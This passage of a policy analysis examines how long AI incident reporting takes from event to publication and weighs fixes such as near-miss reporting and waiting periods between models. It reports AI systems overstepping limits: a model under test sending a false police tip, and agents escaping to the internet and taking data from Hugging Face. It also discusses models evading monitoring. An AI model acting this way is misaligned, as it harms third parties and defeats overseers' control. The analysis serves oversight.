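The longest delays can come before an incident is discovered. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. Even if the model sent the tip on the last day of July, it went unnoticed for about seven weeks. A stricter reporting deadline could have shortened only the time after detection, by two or three weeks at most.

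On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and evaluation. It also asked for stronger security requirements throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alert about nine days sooner in the Hugging Face case.

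Monitoring is expensive. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing power. Darren Kimura, an executive at another company quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, doubts that OpenAI's competitors could absorb such costs as easily. On this view, the amendment would protect OpenAI's lead, and the company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Legislators could answer the objection by limiting the duty to developers above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, although a smaller company can also run a dangerous test.

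An alert also saves no time if the person who reads it draws the wrong conclusion. OpenAI's staff looked into the 27 June alert and let the test continue.

**Old records.** *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, other developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. Legislators could require developers to search their old records at fixed intervals. If they searched every 30 days, an incident that the monitors had missed would go undiscovered for 15 days on average and 30 at most. That is too slow for the 60-day example, where reporting and analysis leave only 15 days for discovery. A weekly search would leave a window of at least eight days for any incident it could detect.

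Developers would object that every search may turn up evidence for a lawsuit. Lower penalties for incidents that a company finds and reports itself would reduce that fear. Privacy is a harder problem, because usage logs contain customers' conversations, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that pseudonyms do not always protect the people in these logs. Logs of internal tests contain far fewer customer conversations, so a duty to search could start with them.

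A **near miss** is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely collect them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a comparison of SB 53 with the EU AI Act by Gomez and colleagues (2026). Gomez and colleagues found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. OpenAI's three warnings before the break-in were incidents of this kind.

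In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance that fills part of the gap. As Hoefer explains, the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A control near miss is an event that stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The guidance sets up channels for sharing both with the three agencies.

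Under these definitions, the agents that reached the internet in May 2026 had probably already caused a full control incident, although SB 53 did not require a report. The guidance also has a gap, since it excludes cases caused primarily by an outsider's hostile instructions.

The 22-day gain in the table comes from starting the clock at the 27 June alert, two weeks before agents took data from Hugging Face, instead of at the 19 July alert. Near misses also give analysts more to count. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. With that many events, an office has a reasonable chance of seeing a trend that it couldn't see from one or two critical incidents a year.

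*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, favours near-miss reporting and recommends that governments encourage early, candid reports. Hoefer points out that candour is difficult because a good report records what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which a plaintiff or prosecutor also wants to establish. One compromise is to bar the report itself from being used as evidence but leave the underlying logs open to subpoena. If the protection also covered the logs, a company could shield itself from a lawsuit by reporting the event first.

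The other worry is the number of reports. Developers could report serious near misses individually and send the rest as monthly counts. Large developers already send Cal OES quarterly summaries of their internal risk assessments, so a regular count would not be an unusual burden.

**Reports by staff.** An employee who sees something alarming may be able to tell the state before the company does. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. In Britain, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed whistleblower protection among ten gaps in AI regulation.

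A report from the team that noticed internet access around 26 May could have reached officials almost 54 days before the final alert. But protecting employees from retaliation helps only if they recognise the danger, and that team may not have recognised it. Companies may also fear that staff will misread a harmless test or reveal trade secrets. A confidential channel to the state addresses most of these problems, because officials can check the facts with the developer before anyone else hears them.

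### A short notice first, the full account later

A developer can report an incident long before it can explain it. The EU's Code of Practice already separates reporting from explanation. In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. If "immediately" means within a day, this is 14 days sooner than SB 53 requires.

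Early reports are often poor, and a small office could receive more than it can handle, though the volume seems manageable. Suppose 80 notices arrive in a year, roughly the number of losses of control that OpenAI allegedly reported. At half an hour each, reading them takes 40 hours, or one working week. If one in ten then needs a 21-day investigation, the eight investigations take 168 days, less than half of one analyst's year.

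Poor content matters more, because a 72-hour notice saves 12 days only if officials can start work on what it contains. If they can't start until the full account arrives 30 days after discovery, 30 days of analysis run from day 38 after the incident to day 68. The usable window is then −8 days, worse than under California's present rule, even though the legal deadline has fallen from 15 days to 3.

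Officials can avoid this by asking for logs as soon as the notice arrives and doing most of the analysis while the developer writes its account. If they need only ten days after receiving the account, the window is 12 days. A two-stage rule therefore needs to set a deadline for the second stage and let officials request evidence during the first. The states' laws do neither, though New York's office can write rules that do both.

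### Faster analysis

Sorting reports by urgency on arrival barely shortens the average wait, but it greatly shortens the wait for urgent cases. In the backlog described earlier, a new report waited about 20 weeks for the only analyst. With sorting, a dangerous case could move to the front on the day it arrived, though this would delay every report behind it by three weeks.

Sorting reports risks putting an important one at the bottom of the pile. OpenAI's responders had far more information than a four-item form contains, and still misjudged the June alert. An office should therefore sort a report again whenever the developer updates it or a related one arrives.

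**Evidence and technical staff.** More analysts won't help much if the evidence is gone. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) notes that the state laws require a report but do not say what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep. Similarly, OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but the EU rules do not require an independent external investigation, according to GovAI.

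The October federal guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did and a root-cause analysis. If an office now spends ten of its 30 days obtaining and checking records, requiring those records to be ready in advance would give it up to ten more days for analysis.

California may also place investigators closer to the evidence. A new state law, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for risk. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials to consider embedding these organisations in large developers' laboratories. Outsiders with that much access are a security risk, and an organisation that depends on developers for work may be reluctant to criticise them. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, which helps more with that reluctance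 than with the security risk.

**Triggers.** An office can decide in advance what it will do if it learns certain facts. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes three conditions that together justify escalating a case before anyone is hurt: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. The last condition would apply if a developer saw its model help somebody with a biological weapon but could not find out what that person did next.

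A trigger lets officials act before the cause is known, which is why the table shows such a large gain. The drawback is more false alarms. When the US government acted against Claude Fable 5 within three days of its release, customers lost the model for 19 days, and outsiders still cannot tell whether the danger justified the action. Officials could limit the damage by matching the first step to the evidence, for example by restricting one capability for a week before considering a shutdown. They should also publish their reasons afterwards.

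**More frequent publication.** The next table assumes that officials review each report at once and that it then waits for the next scheduled publication.

| Publication | Average wait in days | Usable window |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 182 | None (−145 days) |
| Quarterly | 46 | None (−9 days) |
| Monthly | 15 | 22 days |
| Two weeks after each report | 14 | 23 days |

Moving from yearly to quarterly publication shortens the lag by 136 days on average. But even for an incident on the day of a model's release, only about 40% of quarterly publication dates would fall before the successor's launch. Monthly publication is nearly as effective as publishing a separate notice for each case, and it is easier to run.

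Developers and security officials have good reasons to resist public notices about unrepaired faults. Such a notice helps attackers find the fault, and readers may guess which company it concerns even if officials remove the name. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with civilian nuclear power and aviation as a "security-critical" sector. That comparison supports giving security agencies details withheld from the public.

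NHTSA publishes crash reports every month with the company's name. Rather than stay silent for a year, an AI office could publish the type of failure, the model affected and whether a repair exists, and hold back technical details until the developer has installed the repair. That delay needs a fixed limit, perhaps 30 days, because otherwise a developer could postpone publishing the details by leaving the fault unrepaired.

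### Making the next model wait

The proposals so far shorten the total lag. Another approach is to give officials more time by slowing the developer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a developer with a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

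The wait delays a model's use in development but not its release, so the developer could sell the model from the first day. Delaying use in development is what matters to a regulator worried about a model that sabotages its developer's research or evades internal monitoring. With the example's 53-day total lag, a 60-day wait would let officials finish analysing any incident from the first seven days of testing before the developer used the model in development. A 90-day wait would extend this to the first 37 days. At present, the developer can use the model in development immediately, so officials may not be able to finish analysing any incidents first.

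Customers would gain less, because the developer could keep building the successor with older models. Its release might be delayed by the full 60 to 90 days or hardly at all, so the usable window for incidents among customers would be between seven days, as it is now, and 97 days.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that leading companies want rules that suit them and burden their rivals. It seems weaker against the waiting period than against the assessments and inspections. Only a developer with a much stronger model would have to wait, while the fixed costs of assessments and inspections fall hardest on small companies. But a company could make several modest upgrades without triggering the wait and end up with a far more capable model.

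International competition is a more serious difficulty. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and a wait of 60 to 90 days is at least one release interval. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what officials do with the time. If the evaluators cannot access the model or have no power to act on what they find, the wait only postpones the same risk.

Legislators could also require developers to deal with open incidents before releasing their next model. None of the reporting duties described here contains such a rule. The October federal guidance has a milder version, which asks developers to strengthen controls before the affected systems resume operation.

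If "dealing with" an incident meant waiting for the regulator's finding, the rule would seriously delay releases. In the 60-day example, the finding on an incident from day 30 would arrive on day 83, making the successor 23 days late. Each incident stays open for 45 days after discovery, so a developer with 80 reportable incidents a year would have about ten open at any time and might never be able to release anything.

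A narrower rule could require only that the developer recreate each serious incident in a sealed environment, run the successor through it many times, and send the regulator the results. For the incident on day 30, the report arrives on day 53 and a five-day test ends on day 58, so the release goes ahead on time. The test would also catch faults that survive an upgrade, as happened in the Waymo school bus case.

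Such a rule gives a developer another reason to avoid finding incidents shortly before a launch, and only independent monitoring can do much about that. It could also keep a faulty model on sale while the repaired one waits. An exception for successors that demonstrably fix the fault would prevent this delay.

### Changes under way

Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decided how, when and what to report for most of the incidents that became public in 2026. Several governments are trying to change this.

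Governor Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 gave California's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend amendments to the state's AI laws. These were to include a wider definition of a critical safety incident, which would cover the losses of control that large developers had recently disclosed, and a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an independent organisation would check regularly. The order changed no reporting deadline, so it did not directly shorten the lag.

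The resulting recommendations include wider incident reporting, a shutdown power and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California. Widening the definition of a reportable incident would matter more than shortening the deadline. If the definition had covered OpenAI's escaped agents and the deadline had been counted from 26 May, even the fifteen-day limit would have given the state a report at least 41 days before the public announcement.

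Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). New California statutes normally take effect on the following 1 January, so this one would start in 2028 unless legislators treat it as urgent. At the current pace, each leading developer will have released about six more flagship models by then. The verification scheme should arrive sooner, because the executive order requires the application criteria by 1 May 2027.

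The Super Intelligence Force has put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches and other incidents to US federal officials. Until that process has a deadline and a penalty, we can only guess how many days it would cut from the lag. The NIST, NSA and CISA practices are voluntary and don't guarantee a shorter lag.

Federal action could also leave California with less information. According to the text on Counsel Stack, Cal OES can let even a federal "guidance document" substitute for SB 53's reporting rule, so some developers might report only to the federal government.

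Congress could go further and override the states. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that a draft bill Anthropic circulated would replace some state AI laws. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If a federal bill displaced the state deadlines, a 72-hour federal deadline would shorten California's by 12 days and leave New York's and Illinois's unchanged. A 30-day deadline would lengthen California's by 15 days and the other two by 27.

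### A checklist for judging a reporting system

Existing scorecards mostly ask whether the parts of a system exist. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for instance, grades countries on whether they have an official channel, a legal duty to report, coverage of near misses, arrangements for sharing information and published records of how officials handled real cases. A country could meet all of these criteria and still take two years over each report. To judge speed, ask for these figures:

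- **Discovery:** the median number of days from event to discovery, and the figure for the slowest tenth of cases, with incidents from old-record searches counted separately.
- **Start of the clock:** the days from the first internal alert or complaint to the date the developer treats as discovery.
- **Reporting:** the days from discovery to the first notice, and from there to an account detailed enough to analyse.
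- **Analysis:** the days from receipt to the start of work, the finding, any action and publication, with unfinished cases included.
- **Product life:** the release interval for the model family concerned, and how many people still use the old version when the successor arrives.
- **Results:** the share of findings that officials reached before the successor's release, and the share of repairs that somebody tested afterwards.

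Some warning signs are visible even when nobody will supply the figures. A short legal deadline probably hides a long total lag if:

- the reporting form has no space for the date of discovery;
- the clock starts when a committee or lawyer classifies the event;
- the regulator announces how many reports arrived on time but not how old the incidents were;
- the first notice has a deadline and the full account has none;
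- officials keep learning about incidents from victims or the press;
- the official count is zero in a year when companies disclosed serious incidents themselves;
- the average handling time covers only closed cases;
- officials close a case when the developer installs a patch, without checking that it works.
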